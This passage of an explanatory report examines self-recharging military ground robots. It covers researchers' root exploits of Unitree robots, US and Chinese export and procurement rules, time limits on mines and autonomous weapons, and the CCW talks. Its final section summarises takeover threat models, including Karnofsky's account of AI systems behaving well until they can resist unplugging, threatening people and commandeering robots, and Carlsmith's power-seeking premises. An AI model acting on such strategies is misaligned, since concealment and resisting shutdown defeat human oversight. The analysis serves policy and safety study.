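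Laflamme spent about three months examining the G1 and published two new ways to gain root access in August 2026. One required access to the robot's network, and the other started from Bluetooth range. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) reports Laflamme's warning that an attacker could spy through the robot or disable its collision detection. The G1 weighs about 90 lb (41 kg), so it could injure somebody without a weapon.

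The Bluetooth attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which didn't check whether a user requesting information about a robot owned it. Unitree fixed the flaw within about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme described the cooperation as close to ideal and a big improvement on 2025, when Unitree stopped answering researchers. Qiao reports that the company set up a security department in the second half of 2025.

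The cloud fix stopped people from using their accounts to unlock other owners' robots, but the flaws on the robot itself were harder to fix. When Laflamme published, no version of the robot's software had been confirmed to fix either flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

### Have there been real attacks?

Researchers carried out all the Unitree takeovers described here as tests or demonstrations. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches quoted a survey that had found "no major, publicly documented cyberattacks" on humanoids. The US government keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The Go1 flaw was not in it, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), and neither was the 2026 Bluetooth flaw, according to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026).

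The closest thing to a real intrusion involved household robots. In early 2026, somebody reportedly gained access to as many as 7,000 of them through a flaw that exposed live camera pictures, sound and maps of people's homes, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The law firm doesn't identify the person or say whether they meant harm, so they may also have been a researcher.

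The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none have happened. An attacker who copied camera footage might leave no sign that an owner would notice, and a violent takeover could be mistaken for a malfunction. DARKNAVY's Zikai Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot and that a four-legged robot had run into children at a Beijing exhibition. Xu didn't attribute either accident to hacking.

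### Always charged, always reachable

None of these tests is known to have involved a robot that charged itself. But a self-charging robot like the Jaguar could stay switched on and connected for weeks, which would give an attacker more time to use a flaw. It would also be online to receive the repair. A simple estimate of the exposure is:

exposed hours = hours reachable per day × (days until the maker releases a fix + days until the robot installs it)

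Suppose a self-charging robot is reachable all day and installs each fix within a day. A second robot is switched on for three hours a day, and its owner installs fixes by hand, on average 90 days after their release.

| Time until the maker releases a fix | Self-charging robot | Robot used three hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 72 hours | 276 hours |
| 12 days | 312 hours | 306 hours |
| 60 days | 1,464 hours | 450 hours |

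With these invented figures, staying connected is safer only if the maker releases a fix within about 12 days. Unitree cancelled the Go1 key in two days but took about two months to complete the 2026 cloud repair. It made both changes on its own side, so they protected robots without an update. Fixes to the software on the robot would follow the pattern in the table, and these have taken Unitree longer.

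Mayoral-Vilches advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robot only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. The isolated network would also stop the G1 from sending reports to its maker, but someone would then have to load updates onto the robot manually.

Charging stations could also help an infection spread, because they regularly bring robots within Bluetooth range of each other. In the worst case, if every infected robot infected one more per charging cycle, the infection would spread from one robot to 32 in five cycles. Using separate stations or switching off Bluetooth after setup would slow the spread.

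Self-charging would also help a hijacker keep control of the robot. If soldiers change the batteries by hand, a hijacked robot eventually stops and somebody may inspect it. A robot that docks by itself could look normal for months, returning to its charger every day while an outsider used its cameras.

### Bans on new models

The US government has responded mainly by restricting foreign robots. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new models of foreign-made mobile robots from receiving the approval they need to be sold in the United States. The security assessment behind the decision warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots", according to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026). K&L Gates reports that the assessment cited the Go1 service, the 2025 Bluetooth flaw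 and the household robots as evidence.

The ban covers humanoids, four-legged robots and robot vacuums from every foreign country, but models that already had approval can stay on sale. The FCC (2026) also states in a fact sheet that the ban doesn't affect purchases or use by the federal government. Ma (2026) reports in *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that Unitree told investors its main existing products could still be sold in the United States but future ones might not be. China accused the United States of protectionism, according to Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026).

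The accusation has some basis, because the rule depends on where a robot is made. An insecure American robot can still get approval, while a well-protected one from an allied country needs an exemption from the Pentagon. Applicants must submit a plan to move production to the United States, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC adds foreign produced robotics power inverters to covered list* (2026). Even so, a ban on foreign products could reduce the risk that a foreign government later orders a manufacturer to misuse its access, which a security test might miss.

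The FCC's rules would have blocked software updates for robots already in use, so the agency suspended that restriction until at least 1 January 2029, according to its *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026). The suspension allows known flaws to be repaired, but it also means the manufacturer can still change the software on robots that the government considers a risk.

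In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) reports. From 30 June 2026 the Pentagon cannot sign or renew contracts directly with listed companies, and a ban on indirect contracts follows a year later, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. A defence bill that the House of Representatives passed in July would also bar the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots made by foreign adversaries, but that provision doesn't cover four-legged robots.

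From 29 December 2026, China will also require companies to have a licence to export large, powerful humanoids, because other countries could use them for military purposes, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'*. The rules cover robots that weigh at least 80 kg with their battery. The G1 weighs about half that, though separate limits on speed and operating temperature could apply to some smaller robots.

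### How much better protected are military robots?

An army can keep a purpose-built robot off the public internet, give it its own encryption keys and do without the manufacturer's cloud service. These measures would block most of the routes used against Unitree's robots. Encryption alone is not enough, because Unitree encrypted its Bluetooth messages but gave every robot the same keys.

Shared keys would be especially dangerous in war, because an enemy can capture a robot and take it apart. If all the robots in a fleet used one key, a single captured machine could expose the rest. With a separate key for each robot, the army could cancel the captured one's key and keep using the others.

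Commercial parts make military robots more like the G1. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1 combines its manufacturer's own control software with widely used open-source software that passes messages between the robot's components, and that these messages were unencrypted. If a military robot had the same arrangement behind a secure radio, a compromised camera or navigation module could send commands from inside the robot without breaking the radio's encryption. Tencore's effort to replace Chinese parts in its ground robots could reduce the risk of supplier tampering, but it wouldn't remove ordinary programming mistakes.

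Robots built for military work can also have simple flaws. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (December 2026) described a way to hijack a "military-style" robot dog through an administration page left open. There is no public evidence that anyone has hijacked an armed ground robot in combat, but armies have good reasons to keep such an incident secret.

On an armed robot, the computer that checks for human approval should be separate from the one that handles driving and communications. In the DARKNAVY demonstration, the attackers bypassed the official controller and commanded the motors directly. If one computer ran everything, an attacker with root access might be able to bypass the firing check the same way. A physical switch that cuts power to the trigger would still work, but a soldier would have to set it before the robot left, so it would not protect a robot sent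 out ready to fire.

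## Battery life and time limits in the law on weapons

The law can also limit how long a weapon operates. One treaty on land mines already does this by relying on batteries running out. The rules for autonomous weapons, many still only proposals, rely on people to set and enforce a time limit.

### Mines that have to stop working

Land mines can keep killing after a war ends because they need no operator. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting particular kinds of weapons, agreed to shorten the life of some mines. Their agreement, Amended Protocol II, took effect in December 1998 and had 106 parties in July 2025, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. A separate 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines outright, but only for countries that have joined it.

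The United Nations' *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) combines self-destruction, which destroys the mine automatically, with self-deactivation as a backup in case that fails. It defines self-deactivation as the "irreversible exhaustion of a component, for example, a battery" that the mine needs to operate. Once its battery is dead, a mine with an electronic fuse can't detonate as designed, so stepping on it should no longer set it off. Its explosive stays in the ground, and somebody still has to clear it.

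The requirements depend on the type of mine and how it reaches the ground.

| Type of mine | Delivery | Must it stop working by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel | Artillery, rocket or aircraft | Yes |
| Anti-personnel | By hand | Yes, unless it is in a marked, protected and monitored area that soldiers clear before leaving |
| Anti-vehicle | Artillery, rocket or aircraft | Only "to the extent feasible", with no set number of days |
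| Anti-vehicle | By hand | No |

A TerMIT 2.0 laying anti-tank mines would probably fall under the last row, even if its operator were many kilometres away. Mines that a land-based system delivers from less than 500 metres away don't count as "remotely delivered", so these mines would not need a timer or a battery that runs out.

For anti-personnel mines, the protocol's Technical Annex gives exact figures. Suppose an army scatters 1,000 of them from aircraft. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, so up to 100 may be left. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work, which leaves a single mine. If self-destruction only just meets its limit, the backup has to disable 99 of the remaining 100:

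mines still working = mines laid × share that fail to self-destruct × share whose backup also fails

1,000 × 10% × 1% = 1

With better self-destruction, the backup could be less reliable. If only 20 mines were left after 30 days, one in 20 backups could fail.

The annex sets no limit for the time between day 30 and day 120, so as many as 100 mines could stay live for up to three more months. The figures are design standards, which real mines may not meet after years in storage. Even if the mines met them, an army that scattered 100,000 could leave 100 still live after day 120.

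An army may lay anti-personnel mines by hand without the mechanisms if it instead marks and fences the area, has soldiers monitor it and clears the mines before abandoning it. If an enemy attack drives the soldiers out, these duties lapse until the army regains the area. A battery is most useful as a time limit in that situation, because it runs down whether or not anybody is there.

Some directional mines, which throw fragments over an arc of less than 90 degrees, may be used without the fence for up to 72 hours. The mine doesn't need a built-in mechanism to enforce this limit, but the unit that placed it must stay close by, and soldiers must keep civilians away.

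### Why recharging removes the safeguard

Self-deactivation works only if the battery's exhaustion is irreversible. If a mine's battery holds 10 Wh and must be empty within 120 days, the fuse must draw at least 3.5 milliwatts on average. On the assumptions used earlier for a vehicle's solar panel, one square centimetre of panel collects 0.09 Wh a day, an average of 3.75 milliwatts. A solar cell the size of a fingernail could therefore keep a mine that lay in the open working until some part broke.

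Battery life doesn't set a lasting limit on how long a self-charging robot can operate. An empty battery stops the robot only until somebody connects it to power, and if the robot docks in time, the battery never runs out. The Jaguar's self-destruct function, which the army added in case of capture, doesn't set a time limit either.

The protocol doesn't cover a robot with a gun, since it defines a mine as a munition designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A robot loaded with explosives might meet that definition if it parked beside a road and blew up when somebody approached. If it was primarily designed to attack people, it would need either a fenced area or both self-destruction and self-deactivation, and a rechargeable battery would not be enough.

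A maker could restore the safeguard by powering the gun's firing circuit from a separate, non-rechargeable battery. If the circuit drew 1 W, a 120 Wh battery would last five days. After that, the robot could still drive and recharge its main battery, but it could not shoot until a soldier replaced the firing battery. No known ground robot has this arrangement.

### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, asked governments to adopt binding rules on autonomous weapons. It recommended banning those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it proposed several kinds of limit:

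- the types of target, such as only objects that are military by nature
- how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale
- the situations in which an army uses it, such as only where there are no civilians
- human supervision, with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The time limit matters because a person who activates an autonomous weapon judges the situation at that moment. An empty road may have refugees on it two days later. Even if nothing changes, a longer deployment gives the software more chances to make a mistake:

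expected mistakes = people passing per hour × hours × share misidentified as targets

Suppose five civilians pass a sentry robot every hour and its software mistakes one in 1,000 for a target. The expected number of mistakes is 0.36 over 72 hours and almost 11 over 90 days. These figures are invented, and real mistakes would tend to cluster, for instance in fog. But the expected number grows with every extra hour unless somebody corrects the software or civilians leave the area.

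Area and scale have similar effects. A robot that patrols 20 km of road will meet more people than one that watches a single gate. Armies have a simple way to limit scale, which is to restrict ammunition, because a robot with 20 rounds can fire only 20 times, whatever its software does.

The ICRC didn't propose a number of hours. A single number would be hard to defend, because three days on a closed mountain pass may be safer than ten minutes in a town. But without one, a commander could choose three months and still claim to have set a limit.

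The ICRC was still raising its concern about prediction in November 2026. In a statement reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, it contrasted autonomous weapons, which can be unpredictable, with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is department policy, not a treaty or statute. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires testing to show that they complete engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that can't do that must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

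On a narrow reading of the requirement, the timeframe applies to each attack, so a sentry that had been out for three weeks would comply if it finished each exchange of fire quickly. On a broad reading, the timeframe also covers the whole period the commander meant the weapon to operate. The broad reading seems better, because a commander who plans a three-day mission presumably doesn't intend any attacks in the third week. But on either reading, a commander who wanted the sentry to operate "until further notice" would have set no end date for it to exceed.

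The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this doesn't require manual control. A person can assess the conditions and decide to deploy a weapon, which then operates autonomously. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, cited by Just Security, the United States described the phrase as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. One decision could therefore cover many later attacks, and the directive sets no time limit after which somebody has to decide again.

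Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt. Supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects such as drones are also exempt, but a sentry that chose people to shoot would need approval.

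An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it outside the original approval. This list does not include endurance, so if an army added a charging station that extended a robot's patrol from one day to three months, the robot would need another review only if officials decided that its mission or surroundings had changed substantially.

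The 2023 version also dropped the 2012 rule that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets by themselves when communications were lost. The change may be smaller than it looks, because a robot that started choosing its own targets when the link failed would have an autonomous mode and so would need the senior review unless another exemption applied. But officials can now approve a capability that the 2012 version required designers to exclude from these weapons.

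The directive does not cover mines or unarmed vehicles, so it puts no time limit on a supply robot that recharges itself. Fitting a gun to that robot would bring it under the directive.

The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), set a deadline of 3 September for a revision and required a review every year after that. The deadline has passed, and there is no known public report that the Pentagon has issued the new text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force.

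The memorandum suggests what the revision might contain. It calls for military AI that people can control, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. A robot that keeps operating out of contact doesn't meet that definition while the link is down. The memorandum also directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling AI systems that troops depend on without the government's approval. This would protect the army from its suppliers, but it would also remove one way to stop a robot.

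NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which states that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human was always involved in critical operational decisions. But in June, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill would make the requirement harder for the Pentagon to drop but would not make it more precise.

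Any time limit also depends on someone monitoring the weapon after deployment. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the 10 didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons, so this doesn't show that the military has lost track of any system in the field.

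### The talks in Geneva

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted "elements" of a possible agreement. In September 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate from the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), the main campaign for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that the number had passed 70 by August 2026.

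States still disagreed about the draft's content. Early in 2026, some participants complained that it had dropped earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. One delegation wanted to ban unpredictable systems, as the ICRC does. Predictability matters for long deployments because a weapon that behaves predictably for an hour may not after a month of mud, wear and software updates.

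The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. According to a United Nations transcript, they had agreed on a set of elements "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether these would become a treaty. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Later press coverage dealt mostly with whether the rules would be binding, and little with limits on how long a weapon could operate.

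The CCW's Review Conference, which ran from 16 November to the early hours of 21 November, had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a binding agreement. About 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. LB.ua reported that Ukraine, where armies use ground robots most heavily, was among the states that supported a binding protocol or were willing to accept one.

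CCW decisions need consensus, so a single country can block them. Russia's objections to the procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members finally agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a "concrete result", while Beatrice Fihn, founder of the international law campaign group Lex International, described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

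Opponents of a treaty don't argue that autonomous weapons should be free of all rules. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and call off an attack if the target turns out to be wrong. At the previous Review Conference, in 2021, the American delegation said a non-binding text could clarify what these laws require and encourage responsible behaviour, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia traditionally avoids committing itself in advance. States could also revise a flexible text more easily as the technology changed.

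Existing law sets no specific time limit for a sentry robot. It requires a judgment about each attack but does not limit how old that judgment may be when the robot fires. Supporters of a treaty can point to Amended Protocol II, in which members of the same convention agreed on limits of 30 and 120 days for some mines. The comparison is imperfect because a time limit restricts most of what can go wrong with a mine, which stays in one place and does one thing, while a robot moves and its software may change during the mission.

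The states that want a treaty could also negotiate one without the others. Campaigners suggested this in 2021, and the approach had largely worked for anti-personnel mines. Such a treaty would set a standard, but the countries that lead in developing AI weapons would probably not join.

### A sentry authorised for 72 hours

Suppose a commander orders an armed robot to guard a road junction from 8 a.m. on Monday to 8 a.m. on Thursday. The robot has the Jaguar's battery and can drive to a charging station, so it could keep working for months. On Thursday morning nobody sends it a new order. The rules would apply as follows.

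| Rule | If a person approves every shot | If the robot selects its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | Doesn't apply, because the robot isn't a mine | Doesn't apply, for the same reason |
| Directive 3000.09 | The robot may attack only targets an operator has selected | On the broad reading, it must stop attacking or ask an operator |
| ICRC proposal | Proposed limits don't apply | Never allowed against people, and needs a time limit for other targets |
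| November 2026 agreement | No rule yet | No rule yet |

The 72 hours matter less if a person approves every shot, as at Fort Knox, because the robot can't fire when nobody is at the controls. A robot that selects its own targets will carry on after the commander's order expires unless its maker has built the deadline into it.

The battery can't ensure that the robot stops at the deadline, when its authority ends. Standing still with its electronics drawing 500 W, the robot would run down its battery in 32 hours, so it has to recharge at least twice to complete the 72-hour mission. With a 36 kWh battery, it would last 72 hours at that draw and could do without a charger. But if the electronics used only half as much power, the robot would stay on for six days.

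A clock enforces a time limit far more accurately than a battery. An ordinary quartz clock that gains or loses 20 parts per million would be off by about five seconds after 72 hours, and it needs no radio link or GPS. The clock should control the firing circuit directly, since a hijacker might be able to change a deadline stored in the robot's main computer. The non-rechargeable firing battery could serve as a backup and cut off the gun after five days if the clock failed.

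As with the mines, two mechanisms can be much more reliable than one. If the clock failed on one mission in 10 and the backup on one in 100, both would fail on one in 1,000, provided the failures were independent. A soldier who fitted a fresh firing battery without checking the order would defeat the backup.

The directive requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care, but it doesn't specify who may extend a mission. The commander who gave the order is a better choice than the operator. The operator is the easiest choice because that person is already watching the cameras, but a renewal should take into account matters the cameras may not show, such as a ceasefire, returning civilians or friendly troops on the road.

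If each approval lasts 72 hours, keeping the sentry there for 90 days would take 29 renewals. By the tenth, approval could easily become routine. The first commander may also move to another post during that time, so someone has to explicitly take over responsibility. Amended Protocol II has a similar rule for fenced minefields whose mines don't self-destruct. An army can leave such a minefield uncleared only if another state's forces take over the area and accept responsibility for protecting and clearing it.

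Permission can become outdated well before 72 hours are up. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the original approval lets the drones hunt for them one by one. A sentry's order would have the same problem if it named a particular group of vehicles and different ones arrived on Wednesday.

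The safest rule is that the robot's permission to fire ends if no renewal arrives, but an enemy could then disarm the robot by jamming the link until the deadline passed. The commander could make this harder by renewing every 24 hours, with each renewal resetting the time limit to 72 hours. An enemy would then have to jam the link for at least 48 hours. However, a robot that nobody could contact might keep its permission to fire for up to three days. A shorter limit would reduce that risk but let an enemy disarm the robot with less jamming, so the army would have to decide which danger was greater at that junction.

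Driving and firing need separate time limits. If everything stops at the deadline, say 8 a.m. on Thursday, an armed robot could be left standing in the road, where the enemy could capture it. It would be safer to disable the gun at the deadline and let the robot drive to its station. At 10 km/h, a 14 km trip takes about an hour and a half, so two extra hours of driving time should normally be enough.

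Separate limits on driving and firing are also useful when the charging station is outside the sector that the robot is guarding. The robot then has to leave the sector to recharge, so its permission to drive must cover the route to the station, but it need not be permitted to fire there.

| Function | Where the robot may do it | When the permission ends |
|---|---|---|
| Firing | Only in the guarded sector | After 72 hours |
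| Driving | In the sector and on the road to the station | After 74 hours |
| Recharging | At the station | After 74 hours |
| Reporting its position | Anywhere | When the battery is empty |

The charging station can help enforce the recharging limit by refusing to supply power once the order has expired. A robot that left with a full battery just before the cutoff and then ignored its driving limit could still stay powered for more than a day. With its gun disabled, it would be mainly a traffic hazard, and its position reports would help soldiers find it.

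## Whether self-recharging robots could escape human control

People use "loss of control" for very different events. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies it to any autonomous system that stops behaving as its operator intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses it for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A supply robot that strays from its route is out of control under the first definition until its crew recovers it, but no ground robot is known to have been out of control under the second.

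The fear of self-recharging robots covers three different dangers. A fault could make an armed robot attack the wrong people and keep attacking. An AI system could gain control of many robots and turn them against humanity. Or a few people could seize power using robots that work as intended.

### A faulty robot with plenty of time

Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a failing weapon could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on the weapon's power and targets, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

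The study's main example is a set of four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same sensor and software. Scharre asks what would happen if the software mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that an operator has picked, so it has little chance of finding a wrong target. The Harpy, which circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one target.

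The remaining two weapons are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base. If an operator has to approve each attack, they can stop the drone after its first mistake. Otherwise, the drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and it might stay in the air for 8 to 24 hours.

A self-charging ground robot could stay on duty for longer than any of these. For example, a robot with the Jaguar's battery and gun could run for about 32 hours on one charge while parked with its electronics on. If its software selected targets by itself and wrongly attacked somebody once every 12 hours, firing 10 rounds each time, it would make two or three wrong attacks before the battery ran out. If it could recharge itself, it would make 40 over 20 days before using up its 400 rounds.

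Recharging would make no difference if a fault caused a robot to fire at everyone it saw, because the robot could run out of ammunition within minutes. Recharging therefore adds most to the harm from occasional mistakes, which are also harder to notice.

People can be slow to understand what is wrong even in an obvious emergency. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre uses to show how complex systems fail, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve was stuck open. Its indicator light had also failed. A robot that returned to its charger on time every day could seem to be working normally to a technician who saw only its battery level.

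An armed robot could also cause trouble without firing. Scharre compares a weapon that no longer responds to commands to a "mad guard dog", an idea credited to the arms control researcher John Borrie. Soldiers would have to avoid the area as they would a minefield. The robot in the example would stop within a day and a half without a charger, but if it could recharge, somebody would have to cut off the station's power or destroy the robot to stop it.

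A software flaw usually affects every machine that runs the same software. Scharre gives the example of eight F-22 fighter jets whose computers all shut down when the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same time.

Suppose each of 100 sentry robots has a 1% chance of developing a dangerous fault in a year. If the faults are independent, an average of one robot fails each year, and more than five almost never fail in the same year. If a shared flaw makes all the robots fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fails in a year and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The average is the same, but an army that could deal with one rogue robot a year might be unable to deal with 100 at once.

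Self-charging could also affect how a war starts. An army can't recover a Harpy after launch, so launching one is a decision to use force. A reusable weapon can patrol before fighting begins, and Scharre warns that sending out a fully autonomous one could mean delegating the decision to start hostilities. If the robot also charged itself, it could stay on patrol through months of tension without anyone deciding each morning whether to send it out again.

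Scharre wrote when autonomous weapons "generally [did] not exist", so the study relies on accidents with aircraft, reactors and other complex systems, and can't show how often such weapons would fail. But its reasoning about time and ammunition doesn't depend on the failure rate, and it seems right. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops faster than people could step in, which gives armies a selfish reason to keep a person in the decision.

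### What lasting independence would require

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that losing control of a physical weapon is a limited problem because the weapon still depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance, and can do only so much damage before it runs short of one of them. They compare a single rogue machine to an industrial accident.

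Self-charging provides energy, the first item on their list, but a robot would need much more than that to keep operating against the wishes of the people around it.

| What the robot needs | What self-charging changes | What people still provide |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Nobody has to change the battery | Power for the charger, and its upkeep |
| Connection or onboard control | Keeps the radio and computer powered | A working network, or software good enough to do without one |
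| Ammunition | Nothing | Delivery and reloading |
| Spare parts | Nothing, and longer hours wear parts out sooner | Manufacture and delivery |
| Repair | Nothing | Mechanics, and usually a way to recover the robot |
| Survival under attack | Makes the robot easier to find, because it returns to a known place | Cover, warning and protection from drones |

A solar-powered charging station would not need a power grid or fuel deliveries. Under the earlier assumptions about sunlight, about 18 square metres of panels, roughly one and a half parking spaces, would supply one full Jaguar charge on a sunny day. The station could run for a long time, but a person with a hammer could disable it.

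A robot stops when any need on the list goes unmet, so a charger that works for two years won't keep it running if it throws a track after two weeks. Ammunition is a partial exception, because a robot without it can still block a road or watch people through its cameras.

Robots could provide some of these things for one another. One could carry ammunition to another, and Ukrainian units already use robots to tow broken ones. A group could also salvage parts from its broken robots. But if every two broken robots supply enough parts to rebuild only one, 100 robots become 50, then 25, and so on. That adds up to at most about 200 working lives, so scavenging would at most double the fleet's total working time.

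Rebuilding would also require robots that can remove a damaged motor and fit another. No known military ground robot can do this. The Walker S2 humanoid can change its own battery, but that is the same task each time, while repairing a bent axle or a cable cut by shrapnel depends on the damage.

### How quickly a fleet would shrink

The 27 missions that one Ukrainian unit called a very long life for a robot give a rough idea of how quickly a fleet would disappear without replacements. Suppose robots last 27 missions on average and every mission is equally dangerous. Each mission then destroys one robot in 27, or 3.7% of those still working:

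share left after n missions = (1 − 1/27)ⁿ

After 18 missions, or less than three weeks at one mission a day, 51% of the fleet is left. Of 1,000 robots, 23 would be left after 100 missions and probably none after 200.

The estimate uses a generous average lifespan of 27 missions, which the unit considered exceptional. A different average would change the result a lot.

| Average life of a robot | Half the fleet gone after | Left of 1,000 robots after 100 missions |
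|---|---|---|
| 10 missions | 7 missions | None |
| 27 missions | 18 missions | 23 |
| 100 missions | 69 missions | 366 |
| 1,000 missions | 693 missions | 905 |

The bottom rows may be closer to peacetime, although those averages are invented. Most of what destroys a robot near the Ukrainian front, such as drones, mines and artillery, is absent from a warehouse or a quiet border. Most losses there would come from batteries and motors wearing out. Unlike losses to enemy fire, these would be rare among new robots, and many would happen at around the same age. If each robot made one patrol a day and lasted 1,000 patrols, the fleet might stay nearly complete for more than two years and then shrink quickly.

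The number of missions also matters less in peacetime, because a robot can wait. A parked robot's moving parts wear very little, although its battery still ages. An escaped fleet could therefore last for years if it did almost nothing.

Robots that escaped human control would not stay in peacetime conditions if people tried to destroy them. People would know the robots' weaknesses, own the factories that made them and have aerial drones of their own. Robot losses would probably reach or exceed wartime levels, unless the robots could hide or people hesitated to attack because the robots were in a city.

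Replacement changes the calculation completely. If losses and deliveries are steady, the number of working robots settles at:

working robots = new robots per month × average life in months

In April 2026, President Zelensky ordered 50,000 ground robots for Ukraine's army, according to Ryan, a retired Australian general who writes about the war. Suppose factories delivered them evenly over a year, and each robot ran 18 missions a month and lasted for 27. Each would then last six weeks, and the deliveries would keep about 6,250 in service. If the factories stopped, half of those would be gone within about a month. Whoever controls production can therefore limit how long a wartime fleet lasts, even if nobody can reach its chargers.

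### An AI system that gains the use of robots

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky (2022) argues that AI could overpower humanity, but his argument doesn't start with robots. He asks readers to assume that AI systems have formed the goal of defeating people, and considers only whether they could succeed. In his view, they wouldn't have to be cleverer than humans, because there could be so many of them.

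The numbers come from a simplified estimate. Karnofsky assumes that creating the first AI system with roughly human abilities takes 10³⁰ computing operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to create the system could run around 300 million copies of it for a year, over 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies could earn money, pay for more computers and run more copies.

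Karnofsky argues that AI systems could prevent people from unplugging them, even without bodies. They could recruit or threaten people, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and pay someone to rent property. They might eventually establish a "headquarters" where they could run servers and factories, safe from a shutdown. Until then they would mostly behave well, much as people planning a revolution avoid attacks that are sure to fail.

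Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asks how likely such a disaster is, including why AI systems would have harmful goals at all. The argument has six premises about the world by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and can pursue goals.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Building systems whose goals match their designers' intentions is much harder than building ones that don't but still look attractive to use.
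4. Some of the systems with unintended goals seek power over people in ways that have a big effect.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's future.

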